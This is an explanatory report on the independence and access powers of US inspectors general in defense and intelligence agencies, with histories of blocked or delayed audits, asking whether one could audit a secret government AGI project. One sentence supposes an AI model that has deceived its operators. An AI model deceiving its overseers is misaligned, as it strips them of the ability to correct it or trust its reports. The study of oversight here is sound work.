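# Independence of Inspectors General in Defense and Intelligence Agencies, and Whether One Could Audit a Government AGI Project

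## What is an inspector general, and which ones oversee defense and intelligence?

An inspector general (IG) is an official inside a US federal agency who audits and investigates that agency and reports the results to both its head and Congress. Seventy federal bodies have one by statute, including the Peace Corps and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). Reporters, courts and former volunteers can also notice problems at the Peace Corps, but most of those checks are weak or missing at an agency that works in secret. Outsiders cannot see classified programs, employees may not discuss them, and Congress learns about them mostly through a few committees that depend heavily on what agency officials tell them. An IG works inside the agency, has staff with security clearances and a legal claim to the files, and may be the only person in a position to examine a program who has no part in running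 it.

The same difficulty would arise with a government AGI project. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work, and a government AGI project is a program to build it that the US government owns, directs or tightly controls, even if companies do the work. Much of the project would probably be secret, and it would probably sit in or near the defense and intelligence agencies or the Energy Department's laboratories, all of which already have IGs.

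### The bargain of 1978

Congress did not design the office of inspector general (IG) with secret agencies in mind. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026) traces the office to the State Department in 1959, the Agriculture Department in 1962, and then the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, where congressional investigators had found widespread mismanagement and weak internal auditors who had failed to deal with it. A House committee proposed putting all of that department's auditors and investigators under one official who would report directly to the Secretary and run no programs. Congress adopted this model for the department in 1976 and gave the new Department of Energy an IG in 1977. The Inspector General Act of 1978 then created IGs for 12 departments and agencies. The Senate committee behind the Act wanted to end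 the "inherent conflict of interest" of auditors who work for the person whose programs they audit.

The Inspector General Act makes an IG only partly independent of the agency head. The IG works under the "general supervision" of the head or the head's deputy, and of nobody below them. Neither may stop an audit, investigation or subpoena, except that the heads of defense and intelligence agencies may do so for national security reasons. The IG must also keep both Congress and the agency head fully informed.

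Much of what Congress receives from an IG goes through the agency head first. The U.S. Code requires the IG to give the head a report on the office's work twice a year, and the head has 30 days to send it to the relevant committees. The IG must report "particularly serious or flagrant problems" to the head immediately, and the head must forward that report to the committees within seven calendar days. Officials call this a seven-day letter. The head may attach comments to either document but may not alter it. The U.S. Code also requires the IG to send each recommendation directly to the committees as well as to the agency head, and to post it on the office's website within three days unless the law forbids disclosure.

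An IG can recommend changes but cannot order them. After an audit, the agency's managers decide how to respond to the findings, and they may do nothing. The IG can then tell Congress which recommendations remain open, which major decisions the IG disagrees with, and whether the agency has tried to interfere with the office, for instance by restricting its budget or delaying access to records. Any pressure to change has to come from someone else who reads the report. This is often a weakness, but it keeps IGs from having to audit the results of their own orders. The Congressional Research Service raises a similar worry about recent efforts to have IGs help design anti-fraud systems that they may later have to criticize.

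Inspectors general (IGs) are a weaker check on secret agencies because fewer people can read their reports. The laws behind the CIA's IG and the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community (IC IG) do not explicitly require them to publish audits. The CIA IG's twice-yearly report is classified and, under the U.S. Code, goes to the CIA Director and then to the Senate and House intelligence committees. If the Director and those committees do not act on a finding, there may be nobody else who can.

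Congress has its own auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). *Fraud Watchdogs* (Shuppy and Moller, 2025) explains that the GAO belongs to the legislative branch and examines agencies from outside, while IGs work within them.

### Audits, evaluations and investigations

IGs mainly conduct audits, evaluations (which many offices call inspections) and investigations. The Department of Veterans Affairs IG has used all three to examine how long veterans wait for medical care. The IG audited waiting times at several medical facilities in one regional network. An evaluation covers a narrower part of a program or a single site, and the IG evaluated scheduling, staffing and quality of care at the department's health system in Anchorage, Alaska. An investigation concerns what particular people did. At a medical center in Salisbury, North Carolina, the IG investigated allegations that employees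 had manipulated waiting times to meet scheduling goals.

Audits and evaluations usually end in recommendations, while an investigation can lead directly to a prosecution or a dismissal. Audits must meet GAO standards, which require more evidence and documentation than an inspection does. All statutory IGs belong to the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE), which writes the standards for evaluations and investigations, organizes reviews of one IG's office by another, and suggests candidates for vacant IG posts. Its Integrity Committee handles allegations of misconduct against IGs.

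### Who covers what

Eight IGs matter most for defense, intelligence and nuclear weapons.

| Inspector general | What the IG covers | Who appoints the IG | In statute since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense (DoD IG) | The whole department, including the armed services | President, with Senate consent | 1982 |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Interception of communications, code-making and code-breaking | President, with Senate consent | 2010 |
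| National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) | Spy satellites | President, with Senate consent | 2010 |
| Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) | Military intelligence | Agency head | 2010 |
| National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) | Maps and imagery | Agency head | 2010 |
| CIA | The CIA | President, with Senate consent | 1989 |
| Intelligence Community (IC IG) | Programs under the Director of National Intelligence | President, with Senate consent | 2010 |
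| Department of Energy | The department, including the nuclear weapons laboratories | President, with Senate consent | 1977 |

The DoD IG has the widest reach of the defense offices. The U.S. Code bars any member of the armed forces, active or reserve, from the post, and lets the IG audit the military departments as well as the Secretary's own staff. It also places the IG under the Secretary's direct control when an inquiry needs intelligence or other highly sensitive information. Shuppy and Moller put defense IG funding at $529 million in fiscal year 2024, the most of any department, out of $3.9 billion for all IGs. The NSA, NRO, DIA and NGA belong to the same department but have their own IGs. The agency heads originally appointed all four, but in 2014 Congress made the NSA and NRO posts presidential appointments and left the DIA and NGA posts unchanged.

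The IC IG has less authority than the title suggests. The Intelligence Authorization Act for 2010 created the post inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), replacing an IG who could examine only that office. The Director, Jay Clayton since July 2026, oversees an office that coordinates 18 intelligence agencies, as Defense One (2026) reported, and the IC IG may examine any program within the Director's responsibility and authority. But the other agencies' IGs do not work for the IC IG. Under the U.S. Code, when the IC IG and another IG could both conduct an inquiry, they decide between themselves who will do it. If needed, they can get help from a forum of intelligence IGs, which the IC IG chairs but which has no power over its members. If they still disagree, the question goes to the Director and the head of the other department, so two officials who are themselves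 subject to oversight can end up deciding who oversees a program.

The CIA has a simpler arrangement, with a single IG under the Director's general supervision. The CIA's *Inspector General* page describes the office as the only part of the agency that a statute created separately and that has obligations to both the Director and Congress.

The Energy Department's IG oversees a department whose laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia design nuclear weapons. Contractors run these laboratories, and an IG's jurisdiction can extend to contractors. This office is therefore a closer precedent than most for overseeing secret technical work that private organizations do for the government. It gets less attention in discussions of national security, perhaps because the department also handles power grids and basic science.

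The armed services also have IGs, but the shared title is misleading because Congress cannot rely on these officers to check their commanders. The Secretary of the Army details a serving general to the post, normally for up to four years. Under the U.S. Code, that general inquires into the Army's discipline, efficiency and economy "when directed" by the Secretary or the Chief of Staff. The general may also propose inspections and must cooperate with the DoD IG. The Code's *Naval Inspector General* provision likewise has a serving officer inquire when directed, and a similar rule covers the Air Force and Space Force. Service IGs can tell commanders a good deal about what is going wrong in their units. The Congressional Research Service leaves them out of its count of 70 IGs.

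Each IG's jurisdiction generally follows an agency, so a program that several agencies share can end up with no single IG able to examine all of it. Congress has sometimes dealt with this by creating a temporary special IG for a subject, though none is operating now. The special IG for Afghanistan's reconstruction could examine the whole American effort to train Afghan forces, whichever department was paying, while the DoD IG could examine only the military's part.

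### Five parts of independence

Federal law and professional standards require IGs to be independent, yet the Congressional Research Service finds no standard definition of independence. It quotes the GAO's view that independence is largely "a state of mind of the auditor", which is probably true but hard for outsiders to judge. They can more easily check five conditions, any of which can fail while the others hold: how the IG is appointed, how easily the IG can be removed, what the IG can see, who controls the office's money and staff, and whether findings reach people able to act on them.

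The law calls for inspectors general to be chosen without regard to party, based on integrity and on ability in fields such as auditing or law. It also calls for the CIA IG to have experience in intelligence, and for the IC IG to have experience in intelligence or national security. These added criteria are sensible given the material, but they favor people who have worked in or near the agencies. According to ODNI's *Inspector General* page, Christopher Fox, who became IC IG in October 2025, had most recently been a senior adviser to the Director of National Intelligence, whose programs he now audits. The statutory criteria leave room for such a move, though this does not show that his work is biased, and the Director he advised has since left.

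People also disagree about who should appoint inspectors general. Gary Kepplinger, as general counsel of the GAO, argued that they are more independent the further the appointing official is from the body under audit, which would favor the NSA's arrangement over the DIA's. Others reply that presidential appointment brings politics into the office. Kepplinger's argument is also somewhat weaker for a program in which the President takes a personal interest, because the appointing official is then close to the program.

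Tenure is the least protected of the five. The President may remove most of these IGs for any reason after giving Congress 30 days' written notice, and in early 2025 President Trump dismissed a large group of IGs across the government without that notice. The heads of the DIA and NGA can remove their own IGs. None of the eight has a fixed term, so even an IG with an excellent record and full access can be removed within weeks.

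IGs have a broad right to see records and question the people involved, subject to the national security exception. The IC IG must also certify twice a year whether this access has been full and direct. The certification can give the intelligence committees an early sign of trouble, but only with programs the IG knows about.

An inspector general needs money and staff to make use of its access. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Offices of Inspector General* explains that presidentially appointed IGs in the larger agencies have their own budget accounts, so agency managers cannot reduce their funding once Congress has set it. The DIA and NGA IGs draw on their agencies' accounts and lack that protection. The IC IG has a separate account and chooses the office's staff, but only within the resources that the Director of National Intelligence allocates. Congress can still cut a separate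 account. Shuppy and Moller report that for fiscal year 2026, House appropriators proposed a 4% cut for the DoD IG, and Senate appropriators proposed the 7% cut that the administration had requested. The Congressional Research Service cites a preliminary analysis in which the number of reports from some IGs fell dramatically in the first half of that fiscal year, though it does not single out defense or intelligence offices.

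An IG can keep their job and access to files but still lose the means to report. In September 2025, White House budget officials withheld CIGIE's funds. Until money arrived in November, the shared website for IG reports was offline, along with several IGs' own sites and some of the public's web forms for reporting fraud. Intelligence IGs rely less on websites than on access to Congress because their reports are mostly classified. The CIA IG and the IC IG must report directly and immediately to the intelligence committees if they cannot resolve a dispute with their director over their duties, or if they have tried every alternative and still cannot get significant documents.

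## What may these inspectors general examine, and when can an agency head stop them?

An IG can complain to Congress about missing documents only if the office had a right to them. The IC IG's right comes from section 3033 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community*. This section sets out an IG's powers in more detail than the equivalent provisions for the CIA and Defense.

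### What the IC IG can see

The IC IG may conduct any investigation or issue any report on the Director of National Intelligence's programs that the IG judges "necessary or desirable", unless the Director formally stops it. The IG does not need a request or an approved plan.

The IC IG has "direct access" to all records and other materials that relate to the programs the office oversees. The IG may also question any employee of any intelligence agency, or of a contractor to one, if the work requires it. The power to question contractors' employees would matter a good deal for a government AGI project, because the people who best understood a model might well work for the company that trained it.

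Under the U.S. Code, a manager in a secret program cannot refuse to give the IC IG materials solely because they are classified or compartmented. Compartmented materials are restricted to a list of approved people, whatever clearances everyone else holds. The rule covers only refusals that rest on secrecy "in and of itself". A manager could combine secrecy with another reason, such as danger to a particular source, and it would then be unclear who was right. The rule also applies only to materials. The clause on access to employees has no equivalent, although an employee who refused to talk would still be failing to cooperate.

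The IG cannot punish people who fail to cooperate. The Director must take "appropriate administrative actions" against them, up to dismissal or ending a contract, or recommend that another official do so. This should work against a reluctant manager or company, but it helps little if the Director is the one who is reluctant.

The IC IG can put witnesses under oath and issue subpoenas, which a federal district court can enforce. But the subpoenas can demand only documents, data and physical objects, and the IG cannot use them against federal agencies. To get information from a federal agency, the IG must use "procedures other than by subpoenas", which in practice means asking for it and, if refused, complaining to the Director or Congress. The IG also may not issue a subpoena on behalf of an intelligence agency, presumably so that agencies cannot use the IG's office to collect information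 for themselves.

Oddly, if the IC IG needed an AGI project's training records or safety test results, it could go to court to get them from a company, but not if they were only on a government server.

The IC IG needs the Director's concurrence to ask another federal, state or local agency for information. A federal agency must then help only as far as is practicable and consistent with its own rules. The CIA IG once needed concurrence too, but Congress removed that condition from the U.S. Code in 2010, in the same Act that imposed it on the new IC IG. The IC IG can enter any place that an intelligence agency occupies, after giving the agency's head reasonable notice and coordinating with the agency's own IG.

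Some of the office's independence depends on administrative details. The IC IG can appoint a counsel, or borrow one from another IG or from CIGIE, so it need not rely on the Director's lawyers to interpret the law. The IG chooses the office's staff but does not decide every security question about them, so officials outside the office may be able to keep a particular auditor off sensitive work. The IG may hire outside experts by the day, but can pay them no more than the top rate for GS-15, the highest grade on the general federal pay scale, and leading AI researchers earn far more than that.

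The IC IG does not set the office's budget, but Congress can see if the Director proposes less than the IG requested. The IG sends the Director an estimate, and the Director must give the intelligence and appropriations committees both the IG's estimate and the Director's own figure. The IG can add a comment that the Director's amount would "substantially inhibit" the office's work. The Congressional Research Service describes a similar process for the DoD IG and most other IGs, in which the President's budget must include the IG's original request. It adds that one congressional investigation questioned whether the President was consistently following this process.

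### How the DoD IG and the CIA IG differ

Unlike the IC IG, the DoD IG can compel people to testify. Under the U.S. Code's *Additional provisions with respect to the Inspector General of the Department of Defense*, the IG may subpoena any witness who is not a federal employee, after giving the Attorney General seven days' notice. The Attorney General has no veto, and a district court can enforce the subpoena. This power is mainly useful for questioning contractors' staff and former officials, whom the Secretary of Defense cannot simply order to answer. If company engineers did most of the technical work on an AGI project, the IG could use it to question the person who ran a safety test instead of only reading the results.

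The DoD IG also has a general counsel of its own, whose only client is the IG and who serves at the IG's discretion.

The CIA IG's powers are close to the IC IG's. They include direct access to records, employees, and contractors, and the power to administer oaths and subpoena documents held outside the government. The U.S. Code has no rule on whether classification is a valid reason to refuse the CIA IG access. This probably makes little difference, since most of what the CIA does is secret and a right to "all records" would mean very little if it excluded classified ones.

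The CIA IG's right of access has some force because the IG must tell the intelligence committees when it cannot get significant documents. The IC IG has the same duty, and either IG would break the law by keeping quiet about a serious refusal. The DoD IG's own provision does not include this duty. A DoD IG might instead report an ordinary refusal in a seven-day letter or the twice-yearly report, both of which go through the Secretary.

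The CIA IG and the IC IG must also tell the committees immediately when an inquiry focuses on certain current or former senior officials. Congress therefore learns about the inquiry before it is over, which makes it harder to end quietly.

### The powers to stop an inquiry

A prohibition power lets an agency head stop an inspector general's inquiry for national security reasons, despite the usual ban on interference. The argument for this power is that an inquiry can itself do harm. Auditors copy files and interview people, so more people learn about an operation, and the agency head has to answer for the operation if it fails. The objection is that the agency head may also have the most to lose from the inquiry.

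Five of these powers cover the IGs in defense, intelligence and nuclear weapons.

| Who may stop whom | Legal test | What the official may stop | Who tells Congress first | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secretary of Defense: DoD IG, 5 U.S.C. 408(b) | Necessary to preserve national security interests, and the information concerns one of five subjects | Audits, investigations, subpoenas, or access to the information | The IG | 30 days for the IG's statement, then up to 30 more for the Secretary's reasons |
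| Secretary of Defense: NSA, NRO, DIA and NGA IGs, 5 U.S.C. 415(d) | Necessary to protect vital national security interests | Audits, investigations, or access to information | The Secretary | 7 days |
| Director of National Intelligence: IC IG, 50 U.S.C. 3033(f) | Necessary to protect vital national security interests | Investigations, inspections, audits or reviews | The Director | 7 days |
| CIA Director: CIA IG, 50 U.S.C. 3517(b) | Necessary to protect vital national security interests | Audits, inspections, investigations or subpoenas | The Director | 7 days |
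| Secretary of Energy: Energy IG, 5 U.S.C. 421 | Necessary to protect national security or prevent significant impairment to national security interests | Access to certain nuclear and intelligence information | The IG | 7 days for the Secretary to tell the IG, then 30 for the IG to tell Congress |

The word "vital" may be a weak limit in practice, because the official who wants to stop the inquiry also decides whether the test is met. None of the five provisions lets the IG appeal or sets an expiration date for the prohibition. Congress can object, but the official does not need its agreement.

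The officials differ more in what they can stop. The Director of National Intelligence can end an inquiry but has no express power to withhold a single file while it continues. A Director might argue that the larger power includes the smaller one. On a plainer reading, withholding the file would violate the IG's right of access, and the IG would have to tell Congress if there was no other way to get it. The Secretary of Defense can bar the DoD IG from particular information while letting an audit continue. Congress should hear about this from the IG, but other readers of the audit might not realize what was missing.

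The heads of the CIA and DoD can stop an inquiry only "after" their IG has decided to begin, continue or complete it. This gives the two IGs some protection in their planning, because the power to prohibit an inquiry does not entitle the agency head to approve the IG's plans in advance. The clause for the IC IG does not include the "after" wording.

Under the U.S. Code, only the Secretary of Defense, in consultation with the Director of National Intelligence, can stop the IGs of the four defense intelligence agencies; the agencies' own directors cannot. This seems better than the CIA's arrangement because someone outside the agency under audit makes the decision. The Secretary also faces a stricter test and a shorter deadline when stopping the NSA's IG than when stopping the DoD IG.

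The Secretary of Energy has the narrowest power to obstruct an IG. Under the U.S. Code's *Additional Provisions with Respect to the Department of Energy*, the Secretary can deny the IG access to certain information but cannot prohibit an audit. This information covers Restricted Data (chiefly secrets about nuclear weapons and the production of nuclear material), nuclear safeguards information, and intelligence or counterintelligence. An AI model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, would not obviously fall into any of these categories. If Congress placed an AGI project in the Energy laboratories without changing this law, the Secretary might have less power to obstruct the IG than the head of a defense or intelligence agency would. However, the Secretary would have to explain a refusal only to the IG, who would then send Congress a statement.

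The Director of National Intelligence and the CIA Director can also present their side of a dispute to Congress before the IG comments. They must give the IG a copy of their statement, but only as far as the protection of intelligence sources and methods allows. An IG may therefore have to reply after reading only part of the statement.

### What the Secretary of Defense controls

The Secretary of Defense has a further power over the DoD IG that may matter more than prohibition. When an audit, investigation or subpoena requires access to information on any of five subjects, the IG is under the Secretary's "authority, direction, and control". The U.S. Code lists the subjects as follows:

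- sensitive operational plans;
- intelligence matters;
- counterintelligence matters;
- ongoing criminal investigations by other parts of the department, if they relate to national security;
- other matters "the disclosure of which would constitute a serious threat to national security".

For other work, the DoD IG is only under the Secretary's "general supervision". Congress also uses the stronger phrase to describe the Secretary's power over the whole department. On its face, that phrase would allow the Secretary to decide which questions the IG pursues or when the IG reports. The Secretary would not first have to determine that national security required this, because it is enough that the work needs information on a listed subject.

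The last subject on the list is broad enough to cover much of a secret AGI project. An official could say, often correctly, that disclosing model weights, security weaknesses or evidence that a model had deceived its operators would seriously threaten national security. The DoD IG would then audit the project under the Secretary's direction. The IC IG would remain under the Director's general supervision unless the Director formally stopped the work.

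As a safeguard, the DoD IG must tell Congress when the Secretary exercises "any power" under either the control clause or the prohibition clause. An order to drop a line of questioning should therefore lead to a statement to Congress, just as a prohibition would. In practice, this is less certain for an order, because the Secretary could give it as a suggestion in a meeting, whereas a prohibition is a formal decision with a date. The IG would have to decide that the suggestion counted as an exercise of power and then report it.

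### A prohibition at Defense, day by day

Suppose that on March 1, 2027, the Secretary of Defense prohibits the DoD IG from completing an audit of how a secret AI program tests its models. The IG has 30 days, until March 31, to send a statement to the Armed Services committees and other appropriate committees. The Secretary then has 30 days from the submission of that statement to send Congress the reasons for the prohibition. If the IG submits the statement on March 31, the Secretary's deadline is April 30, 60 days after the prohibition, but if the IG submits it on March 3, the deadline is April 2.

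If the Director of National Intelligence stopped an audit on the same day, the Director would have to give the intelligence committees the reasons by March 8. The Secretary of Energy would have to write to the IG by March 8, and the IG to Congress by April 7.

Two months may matter little in an audit of a shipbuilding contract, but an AI project might finish training a model and begin using it in that time. Congress could then learn why the Secretary stopped a safety audit only after it was too late for the audit to affect the decision to use the model. The prohibition would also remain in force after the Secretary explained it.

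### The only documented use

Agency heads seem to have used these powers very rarely. In 2009 a House subcommittee chair, Diane Watson, asked the GAO how often they had done so. GAO's *Statutory Authorities to Prohibit Inspector General Activities* (2009) identified seven agencies whose heads then had a prohibition power: Defense, the CIA, Treasury, Homeland Security, Justice, the Postal Service and the Federal Reserve. When GAO staff contacted the IG's office at each agency, only the Justice Department's office reported that the power had been used, and only once. The Defense Department's office reported no use in the 27 years that the Secretary had held the power.

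In the epilogue to the Justice Department OIG's *The CIA-Contra-Crack Cocaine Controversy* (1998), Michael Bromwich, then the department's IG, described what happened. His office had spent 15 months investigating newspaper allegations that US officials had ignored or protected drug dealers associated with the Contras, a Nicaraguan rebel movement. One of the dealers, Oscar Danilo Blandon, had received a short prison sentence. The investigators found that prosecutors had sought a reduced sentence because he cooperated with them, and that his Contra connections had not affected his treatment. Bromwich signed the 407-page report on December 17, 1997, and planned to publish it the next day.

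On December 8 he had learned that the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) and federal prosecutors objected to releasing the report. The DEA had started using Blandon as an informant again in September. Blandon had told the traffickers he was dealing with that he had cooperated against only one person, but the report would show he had cooperated against many. Bromwich replied that much of this was already public and that Blandon would be in danger with or without the report. He also warned that withholding the report would encourage suspicions of a cover-up.

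On January 23, 1998, Attorney General Janet Reno formally invoked her power to delay the report, and Bromwich notified Congress the same day. She withdrew her objection on July 14, after the drug investigation had ended, and he published the report on July 22 without changing it. Reno (1998) explained in *Statement of Attorney General Reno* that she had acted to protect an ongoing law enforcement operation and had promised to release the report unchanged.

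In some ways this was how the power should work. Reno had a specific reason, Congress received notice, and the prohibition ended when the reason no longer applied. Bromwich thought the decision to use Blandon again was made without enough consultation, but he did not accuse Reno of trying to hide the findings.

The case also sets a precedent that other agency heads could use. Under the U.S. Code, the Attorney General may stop the Justice Department's IG from "carrying out or completing" an audit or investigation that involves certain sensitive information. Reno applied this power to a report that was complete but unpublished. The Secretary of Defense's power is worded similarly, so a Secretary could argue that it also covers publication.

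An agency can evidently delay an IG for weeks before anyone has to record a prohibition. Bromwich had planned to publish the report on December 18, and Reno's formal letter came 36 days later. During that time, officials argued about the report and it stayed unpublished, but Congress had not yet been sent the statutory notice. Reno later said she had exercised her authority "last December", although both Bromwich and the GAO date her letter to January 23.

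Much less is known about the years since 2009, and there seems to be no later public count. The Director of National Intelligence and the CIA Director may classify their statements to Congress, so either could issue a prohibition without the public learning of it. The GAO could not have counted any use of the prohibition powers that the Director of National Intelligence gained in 2010 and the Secretary of Energy gained in 2016. Its list also omitted the Secretary of Defense's power over the IGs of the four defense intelligence agencies. Its count relied on information from the IG offices and covered only formal uses of the power.

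### Can a rarely used power still deter?

An agency head might influence an IG without ever issuing a prohibition. An IG who expects a prohibition might choose another subject, ask narrower questions, or agree to limits on access before starting. This is plausible, but it would leave little evidence, and the GAO did not try to measure it.

The Justice case is mild evidence against a strong deterrent effect. Bromwich investigated matters involving intelligence and confidential informants, both subjects on which the Attorney General could stop him. He finished the work, argued against the delay, and publicly criticized how the department had handled Blandon. But the allegations had already attracted wide public attention, so they would have been hard to ignore. Also, if an IG had quietly decided not to begin an investigation, there would be no epilogue about it.

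There is better evidence that the duty to notify Congress deters agency heads from formally stopping an IG. Bromwich reported that Reno's decision led to "groundless speculation" that the department was suppressing damaging findings. An official who wanted to avoid such attention could obstruct an IG informally.

By 2015, for example, the Justice Department was in an open dispute with its IG over access to records. Its Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, had concluded that the IG's right to "all" records did not extend to some sensitive ones. Paul Light (2015), a scholar of public administration, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that he had searched the legislative record for any further power to limit the IG's access to sensitive information, and concluded that Congress had apparently expected the Attorney General to give the IG everything and prevent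 its disclosure to others. If he was right, the department was withholding records from its IG without using the formal power Congress had provided, and so without the notice that came with that power.

In *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian on All Means All*, Brian said on behalf of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight that secret programs are particularly prone to waste, fraud and abuse, and that IGs cannot uncover these problems without the agency's records.

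Congress responded in December 2016 with a law on IGs' access to information. Among other changes, it gave the Secretary of Defense a new express power to prohibit the IG's access to information. But it also made it harder to treat a refusal of sensitive records as a routine disagreement, because the IG must tell Congress if the Secretary uses this power to withhold them.

An agency's policies can hamper an IG even when no one invokes a prohibition power. The secretary of Homeland Security also has such a power. In August 2026 the department's IG said that a policy from Kristi Noem's time as secretary had hampered an investigation into federal disaster workers who had passed over homes with Trump signs (Newhouse, 2026, *DHS watchdog says Noem-era policy hampered probe into FEMA employees skipping homes*).

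It therefore remains uncertain how strongly prohibition powers deter IGs. Former IGs could help by describing inquiries they dropped or narrowed because they expected a prohibition. The intelligence committees could also publish the number of times an IG has reported incomplete access, which would reveal little about the programs involved. In the meantime, there is a good case for limiting the prohibition power over an AGI project's auditor, but the project's leaders could still delay their answers, dispute what the law required, or fail to tell the IG that certain records existed.

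## How do inspectors general get into the most secret programs, and when have they been kept out?

Officials who want to keep an IG away from a program rarely need the power to prohibit its work, because an IG can only request records about programs it knows exist. For the most restricted programs, someone who controls the program must also grant the IG access first.

### Why a clearance is not enough

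A security clearance shows that the government trusts a person with secrets up to a certain level, such as top secret, but it does not entitle them to any particular secret. Restricted programs keep their own access lists, and whoever controls access must "read in" each new person. The Offices of Inspectors General's *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009) explains that this generally means approving the person, briefing them, and having them formally acknowledge the briefing, usually by signing a nondisclosure agreement.

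This works reasonably well for analysts and engineers, whose managers want them on the program. An IG usually has no such sponsor. The officials who decide whether the IG needs to know may be the ones whose decisions the IG would examine. They can also truthfully say that every extra person adds some risk of a leak.

A program could admit an IG and still be very hard to audit if it admits too few people to help. An IG who goes in alone can listen to a briefing, but an audit needs staff to test the records, a lawyer, and often somebody who understands the technology.

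Defense Department Instruction 7050.03 entitles the DoD IG to prompt and unrestricted access to the department's records, and only the Secretary may deny it. But the right helps only an IG who already knows which program to ask about.

### Who learns that a program exists?

A special access program is a classified program with stricter access limits than its classification level requires. Under *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, the Defense Department must notify the defense committees (Armed Services and Appropriations in each chamber) and wait 30 days before starting one. The law also provides for yearly reports covering each program's cost and milestones and the justification for each new program, although an editorial note lists these reports as having ended in December 2021.

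The Secretary of Defense may leave information out of the reports if including it would harm national security. Programs treated this way are called "waived". The Secretary must then give the missing information, and the reason for withholding it, to the chair and senior minority member of each defense committee. At most a dozen members of Congress receive it, even counting the leaders of the defense subcommittees. The waiver does not cover the 30-day rule, so under the Code's wording the full committees should still be told about a waived program before it starts.

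These provisions do not require the Secretary to tell the DoD IG about a new program, so a program could comply with all of them without the IG knowing about it.

Other departments must also report their special access programs to Congress. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the Energy Department's nuclear weapons work, has its own reporting duty under the U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of special access programs*. For programs in parts of the government these rules don't cover, the U.S. Code requires notice to congressional leaders, a 30-day wait, and a briefing for those leaders before any money is spent. On paper, then, putting an AGI project in an unusual department would not hide it from Congress altogether.

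Intelligence agencies call their equivalents controlled access programs, and the Director of National Intelligence sets the rules for them. Covert action, which means trying to influence events abroad while concealing the US government's role, has a separate procedure. The President must approve it in a written finding, which the intelligence committees normally receive. In extraordinary circumstances, the President can limit access to the finding to eight congressional leaders. The covert action statute does not require anyone to send a copy to the CIA IG.

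### The surveillance program of 2001

In October 2001, President George W. Bush authorized the NSA to intercept some communications into and out of the United States without court orders, if it had a reasonable basis to think one party was linked to al-Qaeda. The program also collected bulk phone and internet records showing who had contacted whom. Bush renewed it about every 45 days, and it ended in January 2007. His White House counsel, Alberto Gonzales, told the inspectors general that Bush personally decided every request to give people access to the program if they were not running it.

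The NSA's general counsel got access to the President's Surveillance Program on October 4, 2001, the day Bush signed its first authorization. The agency's IG got access on August 13, 2002, more than ten months later. These dates come from a volume of formerly classified reviews that opens with the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Report on Review of the President's Surveillance Program* (2009) and also includes reviews by the IGs of the NSA, the CIA and the ODNI.

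It is not entirely clear why the NSA's IG had to wait. According to the general counsel, Bush would not allow an earlier briefing. Michael Hayden, then the NSA's director, did not remember the specific reason, but thought it would have been inappropriate to bring in the IG while the program's length was uncertain and its operations had not settled. He recalled having to "make a case" to the White House before the IG could be given access. emptywheel's *Stellar Wind and the Intelligence Oversight Board Reports* discusses another suggestion, that Bush did not want to brief an acting IG, but points out that this would not explain the last four months of the delay, because Joel Brenner had become the permanent IG in April 2002.

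Hayden's reason is understandable, because he had to set up the program in days. But an auditor can be especially useful while people are still deciding on procedures, since mistakes are easier to fix then.

Once the NSA's IG had access, the office carried out 13 investigations and reviews. In 2005 it found that the NSA's largely manual process for starting and stopping interceptions was unreliable. Some phone numbers and internet addresses stayed under surveillance after analysts had dropped them, and others were approved but never entered into the system. Managers corrected the errors and began comparing the list of approved targets with the list of those under surveillance. In 2006 the office checked a random sample of targets in the United States and found that all of them met the President's criteria. It found no intentional misuse of the program.

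The IG could test whether the NSA was following the President's orders, but had trouble finding out why the Justice Department considered those orders lawful. On December 8, 2003, nearly 16 months after gaining access to the program, the IG asked the Vice President's counsel for the legal opinions. The counsel replied that the request should come from Hayden. The next day the IG wrote to ask Hayden to seek permission for the IG and the NSA's own general counsel to read the opinions.

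Even with access, the IG could fail to catch a problem in time. In January 2009 the Justice Department told the court overseeing intelligence surveillance that the NSA had misdescribed an "alert list" of phone numbers. The NSA had reported that it had grounds to suspect each number of a link to terrorism, but it had never determined this for most of them. By then the NSA's IG had had access to the program for more than six years, and the court had taken over supervision of the phone records from the White House.

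The IG at the ODNI fared much worse. The ODNI, created in 2005, prepared the threat assessments that Bush used to renew the program, yet its IG's staff learned of the program from a newspaper in December 2005. They did not get access until 2008, after the program had ended. The ODNI's civil liberties officer also asked for access, but White House staff delayed it for months, even though both Hayden and the Director of National Intelligence supported the request.

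The Justice Department's first attempt to investigate failed. Its Office of Professional Responsibility, which handles misconduct by the department's lawyers and is separate from the IG, began requesting clearances in January 2006. According to Government Executive's *Investigators denied clearances for probe of eavesdropping program* (2006), the office's head told a member of Congress that it learned on May 9 that it had been denied the clearances, and that it could make no meaningful progress.

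The department's IG, Glenn Fine, had earlier said that his office had no jurisdiction over the program's legality. On October 20, 2006, he requested clearances for a narrower review of how the department used and controlled the program's information. The White House agreed after the November elections, in which Democrats won control of Congress, according to CBS News' *Secret U.S. Wiretapping Program Eyed*. The program was by then more than five years old. The election result may have influenced the decision, but the White House may also have needed those few weeks to consider the request.

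The law has changed since then, so these delays may overstate the problem today. Neither the NSA's IG nor the ODNI's was a statutory office until 2010. But the Justice Department's IG already was, and he still needed the White House's approval to see how his own department was using the program.

### What the joint review found

In July 2008 Congress ordered the IGs of every intelligence agency that had taken part in the program to review it within a year. Five offices did so and interviewed about 200 people. For anyone designing a secret project, the main lesson of their unclassified summary is that excessive secrecy had damaged the program's legal review.

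John Yoo was the only lawyer in the Office of Legal Counsel with access to the program during its first year and a half. He wrote the opinions supporting it without the knowledge of his supervisor, Jay Bybee, and without the usual review by colleagues. Attorney General John Ashcroft approved the first authorization on the day he learned of the program. Later officials found that Yoo had left out a leading Supreme Court case on presidential power and had described some of what the NSA was doing inaccurately.

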